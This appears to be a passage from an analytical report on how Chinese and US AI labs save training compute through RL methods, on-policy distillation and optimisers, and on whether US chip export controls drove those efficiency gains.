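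The two companies' findings may both be right, since Xiaomi's test used specialists very close to the student. Task length probably matters too. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), reports that the one-token estimate is surprisingly brittle in long tasks.

### Back and forth across the Pacific

The idea has roots in both countries. In 2023 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one version of on-policy distillation, and Yuxian Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft published another. Alibaba's Qwen3 report followed in May 2025. That October, Thinking Machines Lab credited all three in a blog post that also became a standard reference. Xiaomi cited the post in January 2026 when it described merging several teachers into MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek cited it in April.

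In February 2026 Zhipu described a variant that needs no separate specialists. The company trains its model in successive RL stages, each of which erodes earlier skills, according to *GLM-5* (2026). As a last step, Zhipu uses checkpoints saved at the end of the earlier stages as teachers to restore those skills.

Nvidia took up the method a month later in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which cites Qwen, Xiaomi and Zhipu as well as Thinking Machines Lab. Like Zhipu, Nvidia uses distillation partway through sequential RL to repair the model, which has 30 billion parameters. On difficult chat questions, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while RL from human feedback reached 80.7 after 160 steps. Each distillation step used 512 answers. If each RL step used Nvidia's usual 2,048, distillation needed about a twelfth as many answers in total. But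 the teacher for chat had already been trained with the same kind of RL, so these figures measure how fast a model can recover or copy a skill rather than learn it in the first place.

By June, Nvidia had redesigned post-training for its larger Nemotron 3 Ultra around several teachers (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). It used the method again in October for Nemotron 3.5 Super, with four specialists and 128 nodes of GB200 chips (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). The method has since appeared in open software. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a version that sends only the teacher probabilities the trainer needs.

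Xiaomi has partly gone back to joint RL. For MiMo-V2.6, released in October 2026, it did one large RL run across many kinds of task and distilled afterwards, mainly to add fields where answers are hard to check, such as game development and scientific research. *MiMo-V2.6* also describes a way to shorten the student's rollouts. The student picks up an existing rollout at a given turn and writes only the next turn instead of repeating the whole agent task, so one 100-turn rollout provides 100 starting points.

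## What the savings add up to

Developers report savings in the six cases that range from about 1.1-fold to tenfold. The table gives the main published factor for each.

| Method | What it saves | Factor | Baseline | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (GRPO) | Memory, and GPU-hours per step | 1.6× | PPO with a critic | Li and colleagues, for the similar method ReMax |
| CISPO | RL training steps | 2× | DAPO | MiniMax |
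| Asynchronous rollouts | GPU-hours of an RL run | 1.5× to 2.3× | ByteDance's verl software | Fu and colleagues |
| Compressed attention (V4-Pro) | Arithmetic per token written | 3.7× at a million tokens | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, by calculation |
| Muon | Pre-training operations | 1.9× | AdamW | Moonshot (other groups found 1.1× to 2.1×) |
| On-policy distillation | GPU-hours to train a small model | 10× | RL on the same model | Alibaba's Qwen team |

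The main factor in every row comes from a group that developed the method or scaled it up. Only Muon has a range of outside measurements.

### Why the factors don't multiply

No lab has come close to the gain of more than 500 times that results from multiplying the highest factor in each row. One reason is that the factors measure different things. Muon saves operations in pre-training, CISPO saves steps in RL, and the tenfold figure for distillation excludes the RL that trained the teachers.

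Two methods that speed up the same stage also save less together than the sum of what each saves alone. Suppose a training step takes 100 GPU-hours, 70 for generating answers and 30 for updating the model. Making generation 3.7 times faster cuts the step to 49 GPU-hours, so the whole step runs 2.0 times faster. A second method that doubles the speed of generation would have saved 35 GPU-hours on its own, but it saves only 9 when added to the first. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that RL papers report both their total compute and how they divide it between rollouts, updates and feedback, but few of the table's source papers do.

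The best experimental evidence comes from ScaleRL, a recipe that Khatri and colleagues published in October 2025. They first tested changes one at a time against a simple baseline, then combined the best ones and removed each in turn, using up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run. CISPO and the 32-bit last layer had each clearly raised the final success rate on their own. But removing the 32-bit layer from the full recipe made little difference on the same 8-billion-parameter model, and replacing CISPO with DAPO's update rule gave about the same final success rate, only less efficiently. Several of these changes probably fix the same instability, so each adds less when another is already in place. Khatri and colleagues still kept them all, partly because the 32-bit layer helped on the larger Llama 4 Scout.

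### How much of the total RL takes up

A method that saves compute only in RL can't save more than RL uses. If RL takes a share $s$ of all training compute and a method makes it $k$ times cheaper, the saving on the whole is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

For a model like R1, a modest improvement in pre-training saves far more compute than a dramatic one in RL. DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train V3, the base model for R1, and roughly 147,000 for R1's post-training, which was therefore 5% of the total. Halving the post-training would save about 73,500 GPU-hours, or 2.5%. A 1.3-fold gain from using Muon in pre-training would have saved about 640,000 GPU-hours, or 22%.

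RL's share has grown since then, though no leading US lab publishes the figure. Khatri and colleagues note that xAI's RL compute rose about tenfold between Grok-3 and Grok-4. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training and more RL compute. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, the coding company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model.

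The share of compute spent on RL or post-training varies widely among smaller developers. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 4,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of 250,000. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours of RL out of about 53,000. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours of RL and 327 for all other training, because its developers started from an existing model instead of pre-training their own.

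| Model | Post-training share of compute | Saved if post-training gets 2× cheaper | Saved if it gets 10× cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EngGPT2* | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | At least 9% | At least 4.5% | At least 8% |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 50% | More than 25% | More than 45% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* (borrowed base model) | 84% | 42% | 75% |

For a model like Composer 1.5, methods that halve the compute used for RL save at least a quarter of total training compute, ten times the share they would have saved on R1. RL's share of training compute in the Chinese frontier models of 2026 is probably between V3.2's and Composer's, but that is a guess.

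The share also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or arithmetic. In *EngGPT2*, post-training took 1.6% of the GPU-hours but only 0.6% of the arithmetic, because chips spend much of their time waiting during generation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL stage with 10% of the arithmetic takes 18% of the GPU-hours. Scheduling methods such as asynchronous rollouts reduce this difference by saving GPU-hours but not arithmetic.

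### What more RL compute buys

Labs have mostly put the savings into more RL, as DeepSeek did with V3.2. What a saving is worth then depends on how much a model improves with extra RL compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to their runs:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate before RL, $A$ is the ceiling the model would reach with unlimited compute, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B = 1$, the model has made 50% of the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 67% at twice that compute, 80% at four times and 89% at eight times. A method that doubles efficiency has the same effect as doubling the compute, so it adds 17 percentage points of the possible gain for a model trained with $C_{\text{mid}}$, but only 9 for one trained with four times as much.

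Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on the 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. DeepSeek used about as many GPU-hours, on slower chips, to train R1-Zero, which has 84 times as many parameters.

Some changes raise the ceiling on performance, and others only help training reach it sooner. Asynchronous generation reached about the same ceiling as the alternative, but sooner. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. The largest gain came from using a better model. Llama 4 Scout matched the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute the small model used.

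In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this link between pre-training and RL in chess, where it was practical to vary both. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used GRPO to train some of them on puzzles. Models with more pre-training started higher and improved faster during RL. The best share of compute to give RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model trained on mathematical text also improved faster during RL after longer pre-training. RL's growing share of compute at the large labs may therefore be sensible, and savings in pre-training, such as Muon's, should make later RL more productive too.

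Researchers disagree on whether returns level off at the scales that matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and compared Khatri's curve with a straight line, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, a run on mathematics alone followed the line, while a run on mathematics and code began to flatten. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, and Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both curves can approximate the same process over a limited range. Forecasts beyond twice the tested compute are therefore unreliable, and using a tenfold saving to run ten times as much RL goes well beyond that. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*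 (2026) argues against any scaling law that would hold for arbitrary RL environments.

Much of this RL compute may even be unnecessary. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after RL and found that their preferred next tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, where the RL model's choice was nearly always among the original model's top five. They then built a method without RL that collects a few hundred answers from the original model, finds the positions where the model was most uncertain, and trains it to prefer the tokens that led to right answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, this matched full RL at about a thousandth of the training cost.

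If that result holds for frontier models, every factor in the opening table compares one compute-heavy procedure with another. But the result covers school and competition mathematics, where the base model already solves many of the problems. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that were nearly absent before training. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of their RL model's answers used an approach missing from 16 answers by the original model. Long agent tasks probably resemble the hard chess puzzles more than the mathematics problems.

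Frontier labs clearly think RL is worth the compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how they turned to it after pre-training no longer scaled as it had from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Epoch AI considers the public data on RL scaling limited, but thinks RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3.

### Claims about whole models

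The factors can't be multiplied, but estimates for whole models already include any overlap. One such estimate is Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 scales 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. *Kimi K3* credits the new attention, a design that activates 16 of 896 experts, and better training and data recipes. Moonshot's announcement doesn't specify how the company measured "scaling efficiency" or how much each change contributed.

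MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has made the bolder claim that the overall efficiency of the company's M4 model rose 55-fold in two months. According to Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, Yan credited sparse attention, in which only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and computation that uses solid-state drives. A gain that large is almost certainly in running the model on very long texts, as with MiniMax's earlier figures for M3, and not in the compute needed to train it.

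*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. K3 came out a year after K2, so Moonshot's figure of a 2.5-fold gain is slightly below the bottom of that range. At 3-fold a year, that gain equals about ten months of progress, and a 1.3-fold gain from Muon equals about three.

Prices have fallen faster still. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, which also drops when chips get cheaper, when a small model catches up with a large one, or when a provider accepts a lower margin, so it is weak evidence about training.

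### Four to seven times more from each chip?

The best-known estimate for Chinese labs as a whole comes from Azhar and Petrovic (2026), in *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competition*. They visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies with a group of US writers and researchers, and concluded that the labs get four to seven times more intelligence from each unit of compute than scaling laws predict. Their reasoning runs as follows:

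- The United States has nearly eight times as much AI compute as China. At the end of 2025, China had about as much as the United States two years earlier.
- About half of China's compute serves customers, so what remains for training matches US training compute in mid-2023.
- If a model's ability depended only on compute, Chinese models should then be two to two and a half years behind.
- In fact they are three to six months behind according to DeepSeek, or eight according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

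Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency. One way to get their range from these inputs is to note that an eightfold rise in two years means that US compute grew 2.8-fold a year. If $L$ is the expected lag in years and $l$ the observed one, then Chinese labs must be getting

$$k = 2.8^{\,L - l}$$

times as much from their compute. With an observed lag of eight months, $k$ is 4.0 for an expected lag of two years and 6.7 for two and a half.

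Small changes to the assumptions have a large effect on the answer:

| Assumption | Estimated efficiency advantage |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.0× to 6.7× |
| The real lag is ten months | 3.4× to 5.7× |
| US labs also use half their compute to serve customers | 2.5× to 3.6× |
| Training methods everywhere improve 3-fold a year | 1.9× to 3.2× |
| All three changes together | 0.9× to 1.3× |

The evidence for a longer lag is good. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites the researcher Havard Tveit Ihle, who found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that the lag may grow to nine months.

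Accounting for the compute that US labs use to serve customers lowers the estimate, because the calculation uses the growth of total US compute. In 2023 most of that compute went to training. If half of it now serves customers, training compute grew only fourfold in two years instead of eightfold. The half is illustrative, but US labs certainly serve a great many customers.

The last assumption in Azhar and Petrovic's method, that training efficiency stays constant, matters most, because US labs have improved their methods too. A Chinese lab that matches a US model from eight months ago can use eight months of newer research, much of it public. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, that research alone halves the compute the lab needs. So a large part of the four-to-seven-fold figure comes from progress since 2023 that both countries share, and is not evidence that Chinese labs are ahead in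 efficiency.

Learning from US models could inflate the estimate further. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, alleged that six Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of US models, and that this let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If the agencies are right, some of the compute behind Chinese models was used in US data centres. Following a leading lab also saves compute in other ways. Epoch AI notes that several labs reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, though it doubts that such spillovers are enough to close the gap between labs. Smuggled chips could also inflate the estimate. If they make up a third of Chinese compute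 but are missing from the count, the estimate is 1.5 times too high.

Five large labs dominate US training compute, while China's smaller pool is spread across many more companies, so a single Chinese lab may be further behind in compute than the national totals suggest. Chinese labs, especially the smaller ones, could therefore have a real efficiency advantage, but the published estimate is also consistent with no advantage.

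### What the headline figures leave out

The published cost of a model usually covers only the final, successful run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* is unusually open about this, stating that its ledger excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. *CantoneseLLM v2* includes its failures, which used 775 GPU-hours and raised the cost of RL by 46%.

Experiments take much more compute. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in early 2026, and Epoch AI compared it with the estimated cost of their final training runs. At both companies, as at OpenAI, final runs accounted for a minority of the spending. If final runs made up a third, halving the compute for R1's post-training would have saved less than 1% of the research compute. This slightly understates the savings, since a method that reduces the compute for RL also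 reduces it for RL experiments. But developing the method also takes experiments. The study by Khatri and colleagues took more than four times as many GPU-hours as its longest run.

Staff costs are missing too, and at Chinese labs they may partly replace spending on chips. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026) suggests that smaller Chinese firms have spent money on getting more out of inferior chips when they might otherwise have bought Nvidia's best. Such spending does not appear in comparisons of data-centre investment. Azhar and Petrovic found doctoral students responsible for key research, and camp beds at one lab for researchers who stayed overnight. Engineers in Shanghai took the visitors to a bar, then went back to work at one in the morning.

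## Whether the chip controls caused the gains

Commentators who credit the export controls with China's efficiency gains usually conflate two claims: that the chip shortage pushed Chinese labs to work harder on saving compute, and that this work left them better off than they would have been with plenty of chips. There is some evidence that the controls changed what Chinese engineers worked on, mainly in software for the particular chips they could still buy, but very little that the shortage helped them overall.

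### What induced innovation predicts

Economists use the term "induced innovation" for the idea that scarcity drives invention. John Hicks gave the classic statement in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), quoted in Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). He wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become expensive. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk applied this idea to labour in 1962, arguing that American factories mechanised faster than British ones in the 19th century because workers were scarcer in America.

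The closest historical parallel to the chip controls is the cotton shortage during the American Civil War, when British mills lost much of their supply from the southern states and had to use lower-quality Indian cotton. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) finds that the switch led to new technologies that made Indian cotton more productive. The equivalent for AI would be software that gets more out of an H800, an H20 or a Huawei chip, which is narrower than a method that saves compute on any chip.

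Scarcity can also discourage invention. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces. The price effect favours inventions that help with scarce inputs, because scarce inputs are expensive. The market-size effect favours inventions for abundant inputs, because more people can use those inventions. If a method halves the compute needed for RL, a lab that uses 10,000 chips for RL frees 5,000, and a lab that uses 100,000 frees 50,000. The bigger lab gets far more from the same research, even though each chip matters more to the smaller one.

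Acemoglu's 2010 paper works out when scarcity speeds up progress. It does so if better technology makes an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable, and it slows progress down if better technology makes that unit more valuable. The paper is about labour, but Acemoglu notes that the mathematics would work for any input. For compute, suppose a method makes every chip $k$ times as effective. A lab with $C$ chips then has effective compute $kC$, and its model reaches a score of $f(kC)$. One more chip adds

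$$\frac{\partial f(kC)}{\partial C} = k\, f'(kC)$$

A larger $k$ lets an extra chip do more work, but it also gives the lab more effective compute to begin with, so the extra work adds less. Which effect is larger depends on how far the lab is from the ceiling. On the RL curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with $B = 1$, the two effects cancel when the model has made half of its possible gain. For a lab with half the compute needed to reach that point, doubling efficiency raises the value of the next unit of compute from 0.44 to 0.50 of the possible gain. For a lab with twice the compute needed, it lowers the value from 0.11 to 0.08. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, as in the straight-line alternative, efficiency doesn't change the value of an extra chip.

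Under this theory, a chip shortage would therefore speed up RL progress only if labs were already well past the midpoint of the curve. Labs that keep multiplying their RL compute evidently don't think they are that far along.

Acemoglu also shows that if firms in a competitive market already use the technology that suits them best, a small change forced by scarcity can't raise net output. Chinese labs could therefore have gained from the shortage only if they had been neglecting efficiency before it. They may have been, because rivals copy published methods, so a lab that invents one gets only part of the benefit.

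If the controls did redirect research, several signs should be visible:

- Work on saving compute should have grown after October 2022.
- It should have grown more in China than elsewhere.
- Within China, the labs with the fewest chips should have done most of it.
- The methods should save the things that the controls restrict, such as fast links between chips, more than things they leave alone.

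### Evidence of a shift in research

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for changes in timing and place. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for work that links efficiency to limited resources. They sorted it into six topics, among them model compression, memory efficiency and cheaper training. For each topic and quarter $q$ they calculated

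$$(CN_q - US_q) - (CN_{2022Q3} - US_{2022Q3})$$

where $CN$ and $US$ are the counts for each country. The result is zero in the quarter before the October 2022 controls. Jin and colleagues report that China's relative emphasis then rose in several areas, including compression, faster inference and fine-tuning that changes only a few parameters.

This is what induced innovation predicts, but the measure has a serious weakness because it compares the number of efficiency papers, not their share of all AI papers. Suppose that in 2022 each country produced 500 efficiency papers among 5,000 AI papers, and that China later produces 1,500 among 15,000 and the United States 1,000 among 10,000. The measure rises from 0 to 500, although efficiency still makes up 10% of the work in both countries. Chinese AI research grew very fast in these years, and Jin and colleagues show that China now publishes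 the most AI papers in the world. They also count each author separately, so a paper with ten Chinese authors adds ten. With only two quarters of data before the baseline, it is hard to tell whether the rise had already begun.

In their other test, Jin and colleagues compared weekly forks on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the revision of December 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to build on it. Projects related to language models each gained an extra 0.143 forks a week among Chinese developers, or about one for every seven projects, and 0.012 among US developers.

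Forks show that people are using open models, not that they are inventing ways to save compute. Jin and colleagues also identified Chinese developers only roughly, counting a fork as Chinese if it happened in the first 18 hours of the day and as American otherwise. If they used Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's public records do, the Chinese group includes Europe's whole working day and the morning on the US East Coast. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the last of the four events, and that release would have drawn developers to language models regardless of US policy. Jin and colleagues say only that containment is "associated" with the changes they found.

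Statements by the labs' leaders partly support the claim that chip controls caused the gains. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in Sanderson, Foley and colleagues' *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). His remark shows that DeepSeek wanted more chips than it could get, but not that the shortage produced any particular method.

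In their technical papers, labs mostly give reasons unrelated to chips. Qwen developed GSPO because training runs collapsed, MiniMax developed CISPO because GRPO suppressed words that matter for reasoning, and Moonshot adopted Muon partly because good training text is scarce. Companies may have reasons not to discuss export controls there, so the omission is only weak evidence that the controls didn't cause the gains.

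The best-known argument that the controls caused the gains came a few days after DeepSeek's R1 shook the stock market. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that companies with huge amounts of compute feel less pressure to use it well, while engineers with limited compute have to find better ways to train good models. On this view, the controls may be speeding up China's progress, and China will end up with both efficient algorithms and its own advanced chips. The article's main evidence is DeepSeek's results. It doesn't compare DeepSeek with labs elsewhere, or with what DeepSeek would have done without the controls.

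The clearest cases of adaptation are narrower. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slow links to other chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how the company split work between chips differently to make up for this. That change closely fits the restriction, as the new machines fit Indian cotton.

In a similar case, Tencent trained a large language model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, which it could still buy legally, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). But much of the software that made this possible came from the United States. Tencent used Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, which spreads a model's parameters, gradients and optimizer data across many chips, and a compact number format from Google. The paper also notes that American university labs use the same techniques because they can't get enough good chips either. Scarcity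 does seem to make engineers careful with compute, but chips can be scarce without export controls.

### How short of chips the labs were

DeepSeek, the usual example of a lab that scarcity made efficient, started with a large stock of chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, reports that the lab acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls. An A100 does a little under a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the stock was equivalent to about 3,100 H100s. If the A100s had worked as efficiently as the H800s that DeepSeek used, they could have done the final training run for V3 in a little over five weeks and all of R1's post-training in two days.

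US officials alleged in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September, DeepSeek confirmed that it owned A100s, CTV News reported.

The case is weaker still because Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023. Lin and Heim call this an early mistake in the controls, since corrected, and argue that the restrictions had not had time to take full effect when DeepSeek trained V3. If so, it is hard to credit the controls with V3's efficiency, except for the work on slow links between chips. DeepSeek may still have lacked the chips for a much larger pre-training run, which would explain Liang's complaint. But R1's RL stage ran on 512 chips and used only 5% as much compute as V3, so a chip shortage did not limit that stage.

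Other labs could rent chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. According to The Information, as reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls assume governments can track chips after sale and stop foreign companies from using them remotely, but provide no way to do either.

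The differences between labs don't fit well with the idea that scarce compute caused the gains either. ByteDance, one of the best-supplied Chinese companies, published DAPO and the training software that many others use. Alibaba, which is also well supplied, published GSPO and the best-known test of on-policy distillation. Some choices do fit, since ByteDance went back to a critic, which needs more compute, while DeepSeek stayed with GRPO. But MiniMax, a much smaller company, went back to full attention for a time because saving compute had reduced quality.

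The methods are also a poor match for the limits the controls imposed. Until October 2023 the controls worked mainly by limiting the speed of links between chips. GRPO saves memory, but an H800 has as much memory as an H100. Muon increases the traffic between chips. DeepSeek's compressed attention is a better match, because it reduces arithmetic and the H20 has limited computing speed. But most of the ideas behind these methods come from before October 2022 or from labs outside China, as the sections on each case describe.

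### How much compute a discovery takes

A chip shortage may push researchers towards efficiency, but it also limits the experiments they can run. How much that limit matters depends on how many chips it takes to find a better method.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation and hardware capacity used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, took a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they only made the same calculation run faster.

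Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware.

However, the amount of computation used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is more than the 760 or so that a Chinese company can now rent from an overseas data centre before the supplier needs a US licence.

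Barnett's figures also cover only published experiments, and they leave out failures and RL, where testing now takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare update rules and other settings. Eight H100s would need nearly six years to do the same work, even if they were as fast as the newer chips Khatri's team used.

A 2025 study from MIT is less encouraging for labs with few chips. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature for less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained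 at small scale.

Much of the efficiency gain depended on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer and an older kind of network, the LSTM, to a modest level of performance, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At a stricter level it was 29 times as efficient, and at the scale of 2017's large models they estimate 77 times. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in total. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scale.

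The models in these tests had at most 29 million parameters, so the large-scale figures are extrapolations. If those figures are right, algorithmic progress has favoured the companies with the most compute, and a chip shortage also reduces the benefit of new ideas.

Sanderson and colleagues similarly distinguish advances that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and measured how much compute each technique saved. A figure of 2 means the model reached the baseline's final error in half as many training steps, and a figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

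| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention, which speeds up memory access | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three techniques combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but can't stop it, because some advances work even with very little compute. They also find that the largest advances tend to need more compute. They call the last three techniques in the table "compute-independent", but the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model doubled in size, which is a reason for caution about that label.

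The sparse attention row is the most informative. A lab with only enough compute to test the smaller model would have concluded that sparse attention doubled the compute needed, and would probably have dropped it. DeepSeek tested its version on a model with 27 billion parameters. Moonshot tested Muon on a model with 16 billion, and Qwen used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to study what keeps RL stable. Muon came from a contest to train a tiny model, so finding a good idea can take little compute. Showing that it works at scale takes many more chips, and these labs had enough.

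Lin and Heim also argue that if a lack of compute led to better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the industry. The comparison isn't quite fair, because start-ups lack money and staff too. But Lin and Heim are right that failed experiments also use compute, and that a lab with more chips can tolerate more of them.

### Other explanations

Efficiency would have improved without the controls. Lin and Heim cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result has halved about every eight months for 12 years. That is 18 halvings, or a reduction by a factor of about 262,000. US companies have also released smaller, cheaper models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They benefit from getting more out of their chips because a lab that needs less compute can charge less or train a better model on the same budget.

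The effects of a money shortage are hard to separate from those of a chip shortage. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes some of DeepSeek's advances to constraints that pushed it into areas richer companies had neglected, but says the United States imposed only some of those constraints. Smaller Chinese labs couldn't match the budgets of OpenAI or Google even if Nvidia could sell to them freely. DeepSeek is a better test of the controls' effect than most Chinese labs, since Liang says money was not the problem.

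Publishing habits may explain much of the apparent difference between the countries. Chinese labs describe their methods in detail, and the leading US labs mostly don't. If OpenAI dropped the critic a year before DeepSeek, nobody outside the company would know. Counting published methods will therefore make China look more inventive than it is. According to Barnett, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations in its V3 list, but that share may be too high because labs tend to cite their own work.

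Openness may be partly a response to the controls. Jin and colleagues argue that open models became more valuable to Chinese developers once access to foreign technology was uncertain. But their review of policy documents shows that Beijing was promoting open collaboration by 2015, and that both governments supported open-source AI before the chip controls. Whatever its cause, publication speeds up later work, as when Moonshot added DeepSeek's sparse attention to K3.1 Pro. China's very large pool of AI researchers also matters, and some key ideas came through collaborators trained or working in the United States.

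The most disputed rival explanation is distillation from US models, which three US agencies alleged in September 2026 and China denied. That month Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. Reuters journalists concluded from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job adverts that Chinese models learn from US models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

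If the allegations are true, distillation helps explain how Chinese labs built strong models with relatively little compute. But it can't explain the success of methods such as GRPO, Muon and CISPO, which anyone can test on their own data. Groups in several countries have confirmed that they work.

### The November 2026 rule as a test

The remote-access rule is a better test than the earlier controls because it came suddenly and affects some labs much more than others. It also applies to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre may need a US licence if it starts using existing chips to serve Chinese companies above the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

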